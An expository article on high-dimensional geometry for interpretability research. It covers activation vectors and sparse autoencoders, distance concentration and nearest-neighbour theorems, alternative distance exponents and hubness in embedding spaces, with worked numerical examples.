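# Distance, sparsity and volume in high-dimensional activation spaces

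## Activation vectors, features and volume in many dimensions

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, to the next. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. The number of entries in the vector, d, is the dimension of the space it lies in. In large language models, d is in the thousands. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, studies these vectors. Researchers describe them in the language of ordinary space, saying that one activation lies near another, that a group of them forms a cluster, or that a certain direction means "French".

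That vocabulary comes from two and three dimensions, and it often misleads in higher dimensions. *Curse of Dimensionality*, a set of lecture slides from the course Introduction to Machine Learning, opens with this warning. Telling when the vocabulary misleads takes some definitions and some arithmetic.

### A layer with three numbers

Suppose a toy layer has d = 3 and represents four properties of a text: it is in French, it is a legal document, it asks a question, it names a city. Each such property is a feature. When a feature is present, the network adds a fixed vector to the activation, the feature direction, multiplied by the strength of the feature. Let the directions be (1, 0, 0) for French, (0, 1, 0) for legal text, (0, 0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for cities. A French contract, with strength 2 for French and 3 for legal text, then has the activation vector

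2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 0).

We can also write the same state as a list of the four strengths, (2, 3, 0, 0). This list is a sparse code, which means that only k of its m numbers are nonzero. Here m is 4 and k is 2. In realistic cases, m is in the thousands or more, and k is a small fraction of m.

A second text, a question in French, has the activation vector (2, 0, 3). The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here it is √(0 + 9 + 9), or about 4.2. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, 2 × 2 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 4. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors (each √13, about 3.6) gives the cosine of the angle between them, 4/13 or about 0.31. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite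 directions. Each text has two active features and they share one, so the cosine is positive but well below 1.

Two vectors can be similar by cosine but far apart by distance. If both features of the contract doubled in strength, its vector would become (4, 6, 0). The cosine between the new vector and the original is exactly 1, yet the distance between them is 3.6, not much less than the distance from the contract to the question. By the cosine rule, the squared distance between two vectors equals the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. Among vectors of equal length, the nearest by distance is therefore also the nearest by cosine. When lengths vary, the two measures can pick different nearest vectors, so a researcher has to choose which measure to use.

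### From activations to sparse codes

Anyone who opens up a trained network sees the list (2, 3, 0) and not the list (2, 3, 0, 0), nor the four directions. A common tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns activation vectors into sparse codes and back. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons (so d = 512) in a small language model at Anthropic, an AI company. They start from the approximation

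a ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ,

where a is the activation vector, b a fixed offset, each v a feature direction of length one and each f the strength of that feature. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths. It subtracts the offset from a, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a constant to each of the m numbers that come out and replaces every negative number by zero. The decoder rebuilds a from the sum above. Training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus the total of the strengths, so the SAE does best when a few non-zero entries suffice for each activation. Each of the m entries is a latent. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors and tried values of m from 512 to 131,072.

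In the toy layer, a simple encoder could take the dot product of the contract's vector with each feature direction. The results are 2, 3, 0 and 1.2, but the 1.2 for the city feature is a false reading, because the contract names no city. Adding a constant of −1.5 to the city latent turns 1.2 into −0.3, which the encoder then replaces with zero, but this also makes it miss cities that are only weakly present. The false reading arises from superposition, which means that the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions.

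A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector, often does not stand for one feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the toy example suggests. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be broken up, though he admits that this is fuzzier than the alternatives. He finds the obvious definition, a property that people can name and that the network encodes as a direction, too human-centred because it excludes features that nobody understands. Some researchers call any function of the input a feature, but that makes "car or cat" as good a feature as "car", and Olah wants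 a definition that distinguishes arbitrary mixtures from real features. For the geometry, it is enough to treat a feature as a property of the input with a direction attached.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

A sparse code is a vector with few non-zero entries. A data set is also called sparse when it has far too few points to cover the space they lie in. In the lecture slides, data "becoming sparse" in many dimensions refers to this second sense, sparse sampling. The two definitions are unrelated, though sparse codes and sparse sampling often occur together.

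*Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) gives an example with both kinds of sparsity. It represents an English text as a vector of counts, one for each of the 273,000 words in a dictionary. The vector for a 400-word page is sparse because at most 400 of its entries are non-zero. The space is also sparsely sampled, because all the pages ever printed would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible vectors.

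A sparse code and sparse data can each occur without the other. A million texts would cover the toy layer's three-dimensional space quite densely, and each text could still have a sparse code. An activation vector with 4,096 entries may have no zeros and still lie in a space that is almost empty of data. Training an SAE changes the vectors into ones with few non-zero entries, but it doesn't make the space less empty, because the number of data points stays the same.

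### How volume grows

The emptiness comes from how fast volume grows with the number of dimensions. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for this in 1957. If each axis can take ten values, one axis gives ten cells, two give 100, and d axes give 10^d. The textbook section *The Curse of Dimensionality* gives 10 billion cells at d = 10 and 10^20 at d = 20. The 8 billion vectors of Bricken and colleagues could not fill the 10 billion cells at d = 10, and their layer had 512 dimensions.

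Coarser cells do not help much, because even two values per axis give 2^d cells, or about 10^1,233 at d = 4,096. In the standard textbook *High-Dimensional Probability*, Vershynin makes the same point by noting that doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 2^d.

A ball of radius 1 touches every face of the cube of side 2 around it, but it also fills less of that cube as the dimension d grows. In the plane the disc fills 79% of the square, and in three dimensions the ball fills 52% of the cube. Wegner proves that the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions is 2π/d times its volume in d − 2 dimensions. The volume of the cube grows by a factor of 4 over the same step, so the ball's share is multiplied by π/(2d), which shrinks as d grows. The share falls from 79% at d = 2 to 31% at d = 4, 8.1% at d = 6, 1.6% at d = 8 and 0.25% at d = 10.

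In high dimensions, most of the cube's volume lies far outside the ball of radius 1. For a random point in d dimensions with each coordinate spread evenly between −1 and 1, the square of each coordinate averages 1/3, so the squared length of the vector averages d/3. The point lies in the ball only if its squared length is at most 1. The average is 0.67 in the plane, where most points qualify, and 3.3 in ten dimensions, where hardly any do. At d = 4,096, a typical point is about 37 from the centre, while the ball's radius is still 1 and the corners of the cube are 64 away. Wegner suggests picturing the cube's volume as gathered near the surface and around the middles of the faces, though he advises care with such pictures. The part about the surface is right, but the part about the faces is best left aside, because the middle of a face is at distance 1 from the centre and a typical point is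 far from it.

Most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. Shrinking a ball of radius 1 to radius 1 − ε scales each of the d directions by 1 − ε, so it scales the volume by (1 − ε)^d. The outer shell of thickness ε therefore holds a share 1 − (1 − ε)^d of the original volume. The outer 1% of the radius holds 2% of a disc's area, 63% of the volume at d = 100, and over 99.99% at d = 1,000. The same argument works for any shape that contains its scaled-down copy, and Wegner notes that it applies equally to the cube.

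### The length and angle of random vectors

Random vectors show what these volumes mean for data. A Gaussian vector has d coordinates, each drawn independently from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its length is close to √d, especially when d is large.

A standard Gaussian vector's length stays close to √d because its squared length is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean d and variance 2d, so it typically misses d by about √(2d). Near d, a change in the squared length changes the length by only 1/(2√d) as much, so the length typically misses √d by about √(2d)/(2√d), or 0.71, whatever the dimension. Wegner simulated 100 vectors at each dimension and found the same pattern. The average length was 10.10 at d = 100, 100.03 at d = 10,000 and 1,000.03 at d = 1,000,000, while the variance stayed near one half. At d = 4,096, nearly all Gaussian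 vectors have a length within about 2 of 64.

High-dimensional Gaussian vectors mostly lie in a thin shell away from the origin, even though their density is highest at the origin, like the peak of a bell curve. Vershynin explains that there is almost no volume near the origin, so few vectors fall there despite the higher density.

Angles are just as predictable, because the cosine between two random directions, each equally likely to point anywhere, has a typical size of 1/√d. Rotating the space so that the first direction becomes (1, 0, …, 0) changes no angles, and the cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector has length one, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average, and the cosine's typical size is the square root of that average.

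The cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 0.71 in the plane, where the directions meet at all sorts of angles. At d = 4,096 the typical size is 0.016, which is less than one degree from a right angle. Vershynin proves a bound that puts the chance of a cosine of 0.1 or more in 4,096 dimensions below three in a billion. The space therefore has room for a great many nearly orthogonal directions.

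As the dimension d rises, the dot products of random vectors spread out, while their cosines cluster closer to 0. Wegner shows that the dot product of two Gaussian vectors has mean 0 and variance d, so at d = 4,096 values of 64 or −64 are ordinary. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths, which is also about d, turns a dot product of 64 into a cosine of about 0.016. A large dot product in a high-dimensional space is therefore not enough to show that two vectors are related. Distances between random vectors also become nearly equal relative to their size as d rises, an effect called distance concentration.

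These calculations assume independent coordinates or evenly spread directions. Activation vectors in a real network have neither, so 1/√d, the right baseline cosine for random directions, is only a first guess for them. Vershynin gives a more general formula for vectors whose coordinates vary together. It implies that if data vary around zero equally in r directions and hardly at all in the rest, the typical cosine between two independent vectors is 1/√r rather than 1/√d. If activations varied this way in 100 of 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.1, about six times the figure for the full space. A measured cosine of 0.1 could therefore be strong evidence of a relation or no evidence at all, depending on r.

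### Understanding a network as an exponential problem

In machine learning, the growth of volume with dimension usually comes up as a problem for training. A network's input space is so large that a learner that needed an example from every region would need exponentially many examples. Olah raises the same problem for people who study the finished network, and asks how they can understand a function over so large a space without taking exponential time. Checking its behaviour region by region is infeasible because there are exponentially many regions.

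He mentions some ways of avoiding the problem. One is to study toy networks with so few input dimensions that they can be understood completely. Another is to study a network's behaviour near a single input, which is roughly what saliency maps do by marking the parts of the input to which an output is most sensitive. Both methods work, but researchers want to understand networks with more input dimensions, and what holds near one input may not hold near another.

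Olah raises a more ambitious objection in a footnote, and says he was once quite invested in it. If real inputs lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension than the input space, called the data manifold, it should be enough to understand the function there. Photographs, for example, occupy a minute part of the space of all pixel grids, while a grid of random pixels looks like static. Olah grants that the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, but he thinks that for vision and language it "must still be very high-dimensional". An arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side, and each such change gives another direction in which the image can vary and still be a natural photograph.

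This argument rests on one example and no measurement, though researchers can try to measure the number of independent ways in which data vary locally (the intrinsic dimension). But the reply holds even if the intrinsic dimension is modest. At ten values per direction, 20 intrinsic dimensions already make 10^20 cells. Anyone hoping to inspect the manifold piece by piece would need it to have very few dimensions, which is hard to believe of photographs or English.

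A better objection to the exponential count is that it assumes the function could do something new in every cell. After a finite amount of training, networks can handle inputs they weren't trained on, so the functions they compute must be far more regular than that. Olah proposes a way for people to understand this regularity.

He compares the network with a compiled computer program. A program may also accept an astronomically large space of inputs, but reverse engineers can understand it by reading its code instead of tabulating its behaviour. The code describes that behaviour without growing exponentially. A network's parameters, the fixed numbers set by training, also describe its behaviour this way, and there is a finite number of them to read, though it may be hundreds of billions.

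However, parameters cannot be understood on their own. A parameter only describes how one activation affects another, so understanding it requires understanding the activations, just as understanding the line of code y = x + 5 requires knowing what x and y are. Activations are vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the exponential problem returns. Computer memory poses the same problem, which programmers handle by dividing memory into variables and working out what each one means separately. Olah concludes that researchers must likewise break activations into pieces they can understand independently.

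Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 parts with ten possible values each. Studying every combination separately would mean 10^4,096 cases, while studying each part independently would mean only 40,960. If the meaning of each part depended on one other part, so that every pair needed separate study, there would be about 840 million cases, still far fewer than 10^4,096. If it depended on all the others, there would be no saving. Olah claims that mechanistic interpretability needs a division into independent parts, but does not prove that networks allow one. He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

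Anthropic's paper of the following year, by Bricken and colleagues, also starts from the curse of dimensionality. As models grow, the volume of the space of internal states grows exponentially, and the researchers see no way to understand, search or enumerate that space unless it breaks up into independent components. Earlier work had avoided the problem in networks made only of attention layers by describing everything in terms of inputs and outputs. This approach fails once a network contains even one ordinary layer of neurons, which is why the team chose such a network and trained SAEs on it. The method is a form of dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that every data vector can be built from only a few of them.

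Bricken and colleagues also set conditions for a decomposition to count as useful. Researchers must be able to describe when each feature is active, and the feature's effect on later layers must fit that description. Together, the features must account for a significant portion of what the layer does. The conditions don't include accurate reconstruction of the activation vectors, although the SAE's training rewards it. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally built out of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they report that similar features appear in different models, which they take as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model.

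## Nearest neighbours of random points

Researchers often try to find out what an activation vector represents by looking up its nearest neighbours, the stored activations closest to it. The search always returns a result, but the result is informative only if most other points are noticeably farther away, which may not be true in high dimensions.

### The distance between two random points

The difference between two independent standard Gaussian vectors has mean 0 and variance 2 in each coordinate, so it has the same distribution as one such vector scaled by √2. The length of a standard Gaussian vector is about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the distance between two of them is about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. The squared distance has mean 2d and variance 8d.

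Distances concentrate because they grow as the dimension increases while their spread stays at 1. Two random points are 24.5 ± 1 apart at d = 300 and 90.5 ± 1 apart at d = 4,096. A plot in *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) shows this at d = 300, where no two points are closer than 20 and most are around 25 apart.

The usual measure of the effect is the relative contrast, which is the difference between the farthest and nearest distances from a query point, divided by the nearest distance. For a query among a million Gaussian points at d = 4,096, the nearest point is about 86 away and the farthest about 95, so the relative contrast is only about 0.1.

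### A theorem about the farthest point

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, asked how general this effect is. They worked on databases, where finding similar images often means finding the nearest vector. For a small number ε, they call a query unstable if most data points are less than 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest neighbour. The query among a million Gaussian points is unstable for ε = 0.1, because nearly every point lies within 1.1 × 86 ≈ 95 of the query point.

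Their main theorem gives a condition for instability. Let D be the distance from a random query to a random data point, and let p be any fixed positive number. The relative variance is the variance of D^p divided by the square of its mean. If the relative variance tends to zero as d grows, then for every ε > 0

P(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance) → 1.

The N data points must be independent draws from one distribution, the query must be independent of them, and N must stay fixed as d grows. The coordinates of a point may depend on each other. For Gaussian vectors and p = 2, the relative variance is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d, which tends to zero.

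Beyer and colleagues prove the theorem with general limit theorems, but elementary inequalities lead to the same result in four steps.

1. Divide D^p by its mean and call the result V. Then V has mean 1, and its variance is the relative variance, which tends to zero by assumption.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that V misses 1 by more than t is at most its variance divided by t². For any fixed t, this chance tends to zero.
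3. The N data points give N such values. The chance that at least one of them misses 1 by more than t is at most N times the chance for a single one, so it also tends to zero. With probability tending to 1, all N values lie between 1 − t and 1 + t.
4. The largest value is then at most (1 + t)/(1 − t) times the smallest. The mean cancels from this ratio, and taking the p-th root turns it into the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance. A small enough t brings the ratio below 1 + ε.

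The third step requires N to be fixed. Beyer and colleagues describe a case where a growing N would make the nearest neighbour meaningful again. The data points lie at random corners of a cube, and once N gets close to 2^d, the number of corners, most corners hold a point. No real data set comes near that size when d is in the thousands.

### How fast the contrast disappears

The limit theorem doesn't specify how many dimensions it takes for the effect to matter in practice, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations. They generated data sets of a million points with up to 100 dimensions and averaged the ratio of farthest to nearest distance over 1,000 queries. With coordinates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the ratio was on the order of 10 million in one dimension. It fell by six orders of magnitude at ten dimensions, and at twenty the farthest point was four times as far away as the nearest.

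They conclude from these results that nearest neighbours can become unstable in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions, or 10 to 20 in another passage. That wording is strong for a case where the farthest point is still four times as far away as the nearest, although this is much less contrast than intuition from the plane suggests. The distances become nearly equal, as in the theorem, at much higher dimensions, such as those of activation vectors.

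The low dimensions mattered more for search speed. A search index saves time by ruling out whole regions as too far away, but it can rule out little when most points are about as far away as the nearest one. Beyer and colleagues reviewed published tests of such indexes and found that scanning all the data was often faster from about ten dimensions up.

Beyer and colleagues also tested real data, about 13,500 images described by colour histograms reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15% of the queries, at least half of all images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour. When the distance to the tenth neighbour was used instead (q = 10), this was true for 50% of the queries. They treat these figures as a warning, but the figures also show how far real data can be from having independent coordinates. In a Gaussian data set of the same size and dimension, half the points would lie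 within about 1.4 times the nearest distance for a typical query.

### Which data concentrate

Independent coordinates with the same distribution satisfy the theorem's condition, as the Gaussian case suggests. Beyer and colleagues then look for data in which distances might not concentrate, but in several of their examples they still do.

In one of them, every coordinate is correlated with every other. Each coordinate is half the previous one plus a new random number, and the range of the random numbers grows along the list. In the simulations, the contrast fell almost exactly as it did for independent coordinates. This is because a coordinate's influence halves at every step, leaving less than a thousandth after ten steps. Each coordinate therefore depends noticeably on only a few others, and the random variations still average out in the sum over all of them.

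Another candidate distribution has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the later coordinates eventually contribute more to the distance than any fixed number of early ones. The distances concentrate, but extremely slowly. At d = 4,096, the relative variance of the squared distance is about 0.04, the same as for 48 independent coordinates of equal variance. If the variances were instead 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, their sum would stay finite and the distances would not concentrate.

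Points on a line also keep their contrast as the dimension d grows. If the d coordinates of each point are all equal to one another, the distance between two points is √d times their difference in one coordinate, so adding dimensions multiplies every distance by the same factor and leaves the ratios unchanged. Beyer and colleagues simulated points on a plane in up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast stayed about as high as for ordinary data in one or two dimensions.

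Like cosines, distances depend on how many directions the data vary in. If the data vary equally in r directions and hardly at all in the rest, distances are about √(2r) ± 1, which is 14.1 ± 1 for r = 100, even if the vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

Clusters are the most important exception for activations. Suppose the data form tight clusters around random centres and the query always falls inside one of them. If the centres are standard Gaussian vectors and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, then at d = 4,096 the query is about 9 from the other points in its cluster and about 91 from points in other clusters. Its nearest neighbours are clearly meaningful as a group. Distances within the cluster still concentrate, however, so Beyer and colleagues recommend returning the whole cluster and not only the nearest point. If the query can fall outside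 every cluster, the theorem applies to the clusters themselves, and the nearest cluster is hardly nearer than the rest.

### The converse theorem

The 1999 theorem gives a sufficient condition for contrast to disappear, and Durrant and Kabán (2009) prove in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbour’ Meaningful* that the condition is also necessary. If the ratio of farthest to nearest distance tends to 1, the relative variance must tend to zero. Data whose relative variance stays above zero therefore keep some contrast in any number of dimensions. The proof assumes a sample large enough for the mean of D^p to lie between the smallest and largest values in the sample.

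The theorem also needs an assumption that Durrant and Kabán do not state. The last step of the proof goes from "nearly every distance is close to the mean" to "the variance is small", which fails if rare distances are extreme enough. If one distance in d² were d times the usual size, nearly every sample would show no contrast, but the relative variance would stay near 1. Gaussian data have no such extremes, so the theorem holds for them.

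Durrant and Kabán apply it to a common statistical model, in which a few hidden factors generate all the coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the factors plus independent noise. Without noise, Euclidean distances in this model do not concentrate, however large d becomes. With noise, they still do not concentrate as long as at least one factor contributes to a fixed share of the coordinates. In a simulation where one factor affected every coordinate equally, the relative variance settled near 0.8 without noise and near 0.26 with noise of variance 1. It fell towards zero when most coordinates carried only noise.

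Distances can fail to concentrate even as the number of factors grows without limit. Durrant and Kabán used up to 1,000 independent factors with random weights between 0 and 3 and found no concentration. They take this as evidence against the common belief that only data with few degrees of freedom avoid concentration. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights are all positive. Every factor therefore moves the data in roughly the same direction, and about three quarters of the variance lies along that direction. When Durrant and Kabán made the weight vectors of different factors perpendicular, the distances concentrated as the number of factors grew.

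Durrant and Kabán also compared real data sets. In one, with 25 cancer samples and 9,857 gene measurements per sample, every sample had half of the others within about 1.3 times the distance of its nearest neighbour. Earlier researchers had found this set almost impossible to classify. Four text collections, with 4,563 to 13,649 dimensions, showed far more contrast between near and far points. Durrant and Kabán suggest that data is hard to work with because of distance concentration rather than high dimension itself. The comparison supports this only loosely, because the gene sets had between 25 and 72 samples while one of the text collections had 1,740. The nearest point tends to be farther away when there are fewer points, so a small sample alone lowers the contrast.

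Together, the two theorems make relative variance a test of whether a search keeps its contrast. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to explain why commercial vector databases work despite their high dimensions, and extends it to sparse codes. Two sparse codes of length one with no active entries in common are always √2 apart, so any contrast has to come from pairs that share some. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, contrast survives if a few entries carry most of each code's weight and the chance that two random codes share some of those entries doesn't shrink to zero as the dimension grows. In the paper's simulations, neither property was enough without the other.

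### Two groups 6% apart

Some recent papers go further than the theorem and conclude that distance loses its meaning in high dimensions. According to *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026), proximity indicates similarity in low dimensions, but in high dimensions "this semantics collapses". *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) argues that in systems that find relevant texts by comparing vectors, the difference between relevant and irrelevant candidates becomes negligible when the relative contrast collapses.

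The difference can be small compared with the distances but large compared with their spread. For example, two groups of Gaussian vectors might have centres that differ by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. The average squared distance within a group is 2d, as before. Between groups, the offset adds 0.5² = 0.25 per coordinate, so the average is 2.25d. At d = 4,096, distances are about 90.5 within a group and 96.0 between groups, a gap of 6%.

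Both kinds of distance have a spread of about 1, so the gap is more than five times the spread. A single distance is therefore enough to tell whether two points come from the same group, with an error rate below 1%. With 1,000 points in each group, a typical query's nearest neighbour in its own group is at a distance of about 87.7, and the nearest point in the other group is at about 93.1. The relative contrast over all 2,000 points is only about 0.13, yet the nearest neighbour is almost certain to come from the query's own group.

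The gap is also 6% in two dimensions, since √(2.25/2) doesn't depend on d. But with d = 2 the spread is nearly half the size of the distances, and the groups overlap so much that even the best possible rule would assign 36% of points to the wrong group.

| d | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Spread | Error of the best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 36% |
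| 100 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 1.0 | practically 0 |

Distance concentration makes the groups easy to tell apart here because it shrinks the spread relative to the gap. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the relative variance of the squared distances settles at about 0.0035 instead of zero, since some distances are always within a group and others between groups. The contrast never falls below 6%.

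The identity of the single nearest point, however, does become fragile. If we add noise to the query with half the standard deviation of the data, each distance shifts relative to the others by about a third of a unit. This can easily change which member of the group is nearest, but it is too small to make a member of the other group nearest, because that group is more than 5 units farther away. A researcher can therefore trust an activation's neighbours as evidence of its group, but their order is much less informative.

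A nearest-neighbour search can fail even when distances are clearly separated, if the groups differ in spread. Suppose two groups have the same centre, but the coordinates have standard deviation 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. At d = 4,096, points in the first group are about 90.5 from each other and 143 from the second group, while points in the second group are 181 from each other. Every point in the second group then has its nearest neighbour in the first, so the search misclassifies the whole second group. The first group's points become hubs, the nearest neighbours of far more points than average. Comparing a point's distances with the typical values for each group still identifies both groups perfectly. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) develops classifiers for data whose distances settle at fixed values like these. However, in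 three simulated examples that broke the assumptions of its main theorem, the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule and two modified ones all had error rates close to 50%.

### Relevant and irrelevant coordinates

The two groups at d = 4,096 were easy to separate because they differed slightly in every coordinate. If they differ in only ten coordinates, the squared distance between groups is 8,194.5 instead of 8,192. The distance rises by about 0.014, which is far smaller than the spread of 1. Someone who knew which ten coordinates differed could still assign 79% of the points correctly by using only those.

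Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, argue that researchers often confuse low contrast with the presence of irrelevant coordinates. They tested the two separately on artificial data, mostly with 10,000 points in 100 clusters and between 10 and 640 dimensions. Depending on the data set, all the coordinates, half of them, or only the first ten were relevant to each cluster, and the rest held random noise. The relative contrast fell with dimension in every data set, but the ranking, the order in which a search from a given point returned the others, differed between them.

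When all coordinates were relevant, adding dimensions made the clusters easier to separate, because each new coordinate brought new information. When only ten of 640 coordinates were relevant, the ranking was barely better than chance, scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 puts every member of the query's cluster ahead of all other points. Houle and colleagues conclude that the quality of a ranking may depend more on the number of relevant coordinates than on the dimension.

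If two groups differ by half a standard deviation in s of the d coordinates, the typical distance between groups exceeds the typical distance within a group by about s/(8√(2d)), while the spread of the distances is 1. At d = 4,096, about 724 relevant coordinates produce a gap as large as the spread. The number needed grows in proportion to √d, so the share needed falls as d rises. In a million dimensions with 5% of them relevant, the distances are about 1,414.2 within a group and 1,418.6 between groups. This gap is 0.3% of the distance but more than four times the spread.

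This also limits what a researcher can infer from the converse theorem. In Durrant and Kabán's result, the relative contrast stays above zero only if a fixed share of the coordinates is relevant. If the number of relevant coordinates grows faster than √d but slower than d, the contrast tends to zero even though the groups become easier to separate.

Houle and colleagues conclude from their experiments that searching for all points within a fixed radius is risky, because a tiny change in the radius can make the search return almost every point or almost none. Searching for the q nearest points avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the distances. They also measure the similarity of two points by how many nearest neighbours they share. Two points in the same cluster tend to share many neighbours even if the distance between them is hardly smaller than average. This measure separated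 the clusters better than plain distance when the number of neighbours listed for each point was about the number of points in a cluster, provided that plain distance already separated the clusters to some degree.

### Other ways to measure distance

Euclidean distance squares the coordinate differences, but other exponents are possible. For any positive p, the distance with exponent p is

(|x₁ − y₁|^p + … + |x_d − y_d|^p)^(1/p),

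which is the Euclidean distance for p = 2 and the Manhattan distance, the plain sum of the differences, for p = 1. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, propose using small exponents, even below 1, to win back some contrast.

For the distance with exponent p, the absolute gap between the farthest and the nearest point changes with dimension d as d^(1/p − 1/2). It grows as √d for p = 1, stays constant for p = 2, and shrinks toward zero for p = 3 or more. The distances themselves also grow faster for small p, so the gap relative to the nearest distance shrinks as 1/√d for every exponent. The exponent changes only a constant factor, which is 1/√(2p + 1) for uniformly distributed coordinates.

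In an experiment with ten random points, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Manhattan distance gave more relative contrast than Euclidean distance in 85.0% of trials at d = 2 and in 98.2% at d = 100. But by their formula, lowering p from 2 to 1 raises the contrast by only 29%, and even lowering it from 2 to nearly zero would raise the contrast by a factor of only 2.2. At d = 4,096, that larger increase would give the same contrast that Euclidean distance has at about 820 dimensions.

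François, Wertz and Verleysen (2007), in *The Concentration of Fractional Distances*, show that even this gain depends on the data. They divide the standard deviation of the distance from the origin by its mean, and prove that for independent coordinates with the same distribution and large d, this ratio is approximately

(1/√d) × σ/(pμ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of |x|^p for a single coordinate x. The ratio tends to zero for every p, so no exponent escapes concentration. For evenly spread coordinates, σ/(pμ) works out to the same 1/√(2p + 1) and favours small exponents. For other distributions it can favour large ones. François and colleagues give an example in which each coordinate clusters around 1 and −1, and exponents between 8 and 30 give less concentration than exponents below 1. They also went back to two real data sets that Aggarwal and colleagues had used.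 In one, the contrast rose between p = 1 and p = 2, and in the other, a set of breast cancer measurements, large exponents gave consistently more contrast than fractional ones.

More contrast would not by itself make a search better. Raising every distance to the tenth power turns the 6% gap between the two groups into an 80% gap, but it adds no information, and the nearest point stays the same. Changing p inside the sum, however, can change the order of the points. François and colleagues therefore advise choosing p by how well the neighbours it gives match what the user is looking for.

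They think the choice of exponent depends mainly on the noise. A small exponent reduces the influence of a few very large differences, which helps when noise corrupts only some coordinates. They tested this on 600 photographs of 200 people, with random pixels turned black or white, by checking whether the nearest photograph showed the same person. An exponent of 1/2 did best, and exponents above 1 did poorly. When the noise is Gaussian and affects all coordinates equally, Euclidean distance gives better results.

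## Hubs and inflated cosines in language models

Suppose we list the q nearest neighbours of every point in a data set. With N points, the lists have qN entries in total, so a point appears on q lists on average. In high dimensions, the counts can be far from this average. Some points, called hubs, appear on hundreds or thousands of lists, while many others appear on none. A researcher who looks up the neighbours of different activations may therefore get the same few vectors repeatedly, whatever the activations represent.

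Two unrelated activations in a language model often have a cosine of 0.9 or more, whereas the cosine between two random directions would be almost zero. Hubs and inflated cosines both depend on where the vectors lie relative to the mean of the data.

### Counting neighbour lists

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how many lists each point appears on and used skewness to measure how lopsided the counts were. Skewness is calculated by subtracting the mean from each count, dividing by the standard deviation, cubing the result and averaging over all points. It is 0 when the counts are symmetric and large and positive when a few counts are very high.

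With 10,000 Gaussian points and q = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. With evenly spread coordinates, it was 0.12, 1.5 and 5.4 in the same dimensions. Distances with an exponent of 1/2 also produced hubs.

Real data also had hubs, but weaker ones than the number of coordinates would suggest. Across 50 data sets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with d and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values of each coordinate among the points, which destroys the dependence between coordinates but keeps the distribution of each one. Skewness rose in most of the high-dimensional sets, and in one set of handwritten digits it rose from 0.8 to 5.5. An activation space with 4,096 coordinates can therefore have much weaker hubs than Gaussian data with d = 4,096.

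This also means dropping coordinates rarely helps. In *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) reduced several data sets with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The skewness hardly changed until the number of directions kept fell to the intrinsic dimension, and keeping fewer than that loses information.

Trained networks also produce vectors with hubs. *GICDM* (2026) compares several image networks, and hubs are least pronounced in a set of photographs encoded by DINOv2. Even there, the top 1% of images appeared on lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared on none. Without hubs, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average image, and fewer than 1% of images would appear on none.

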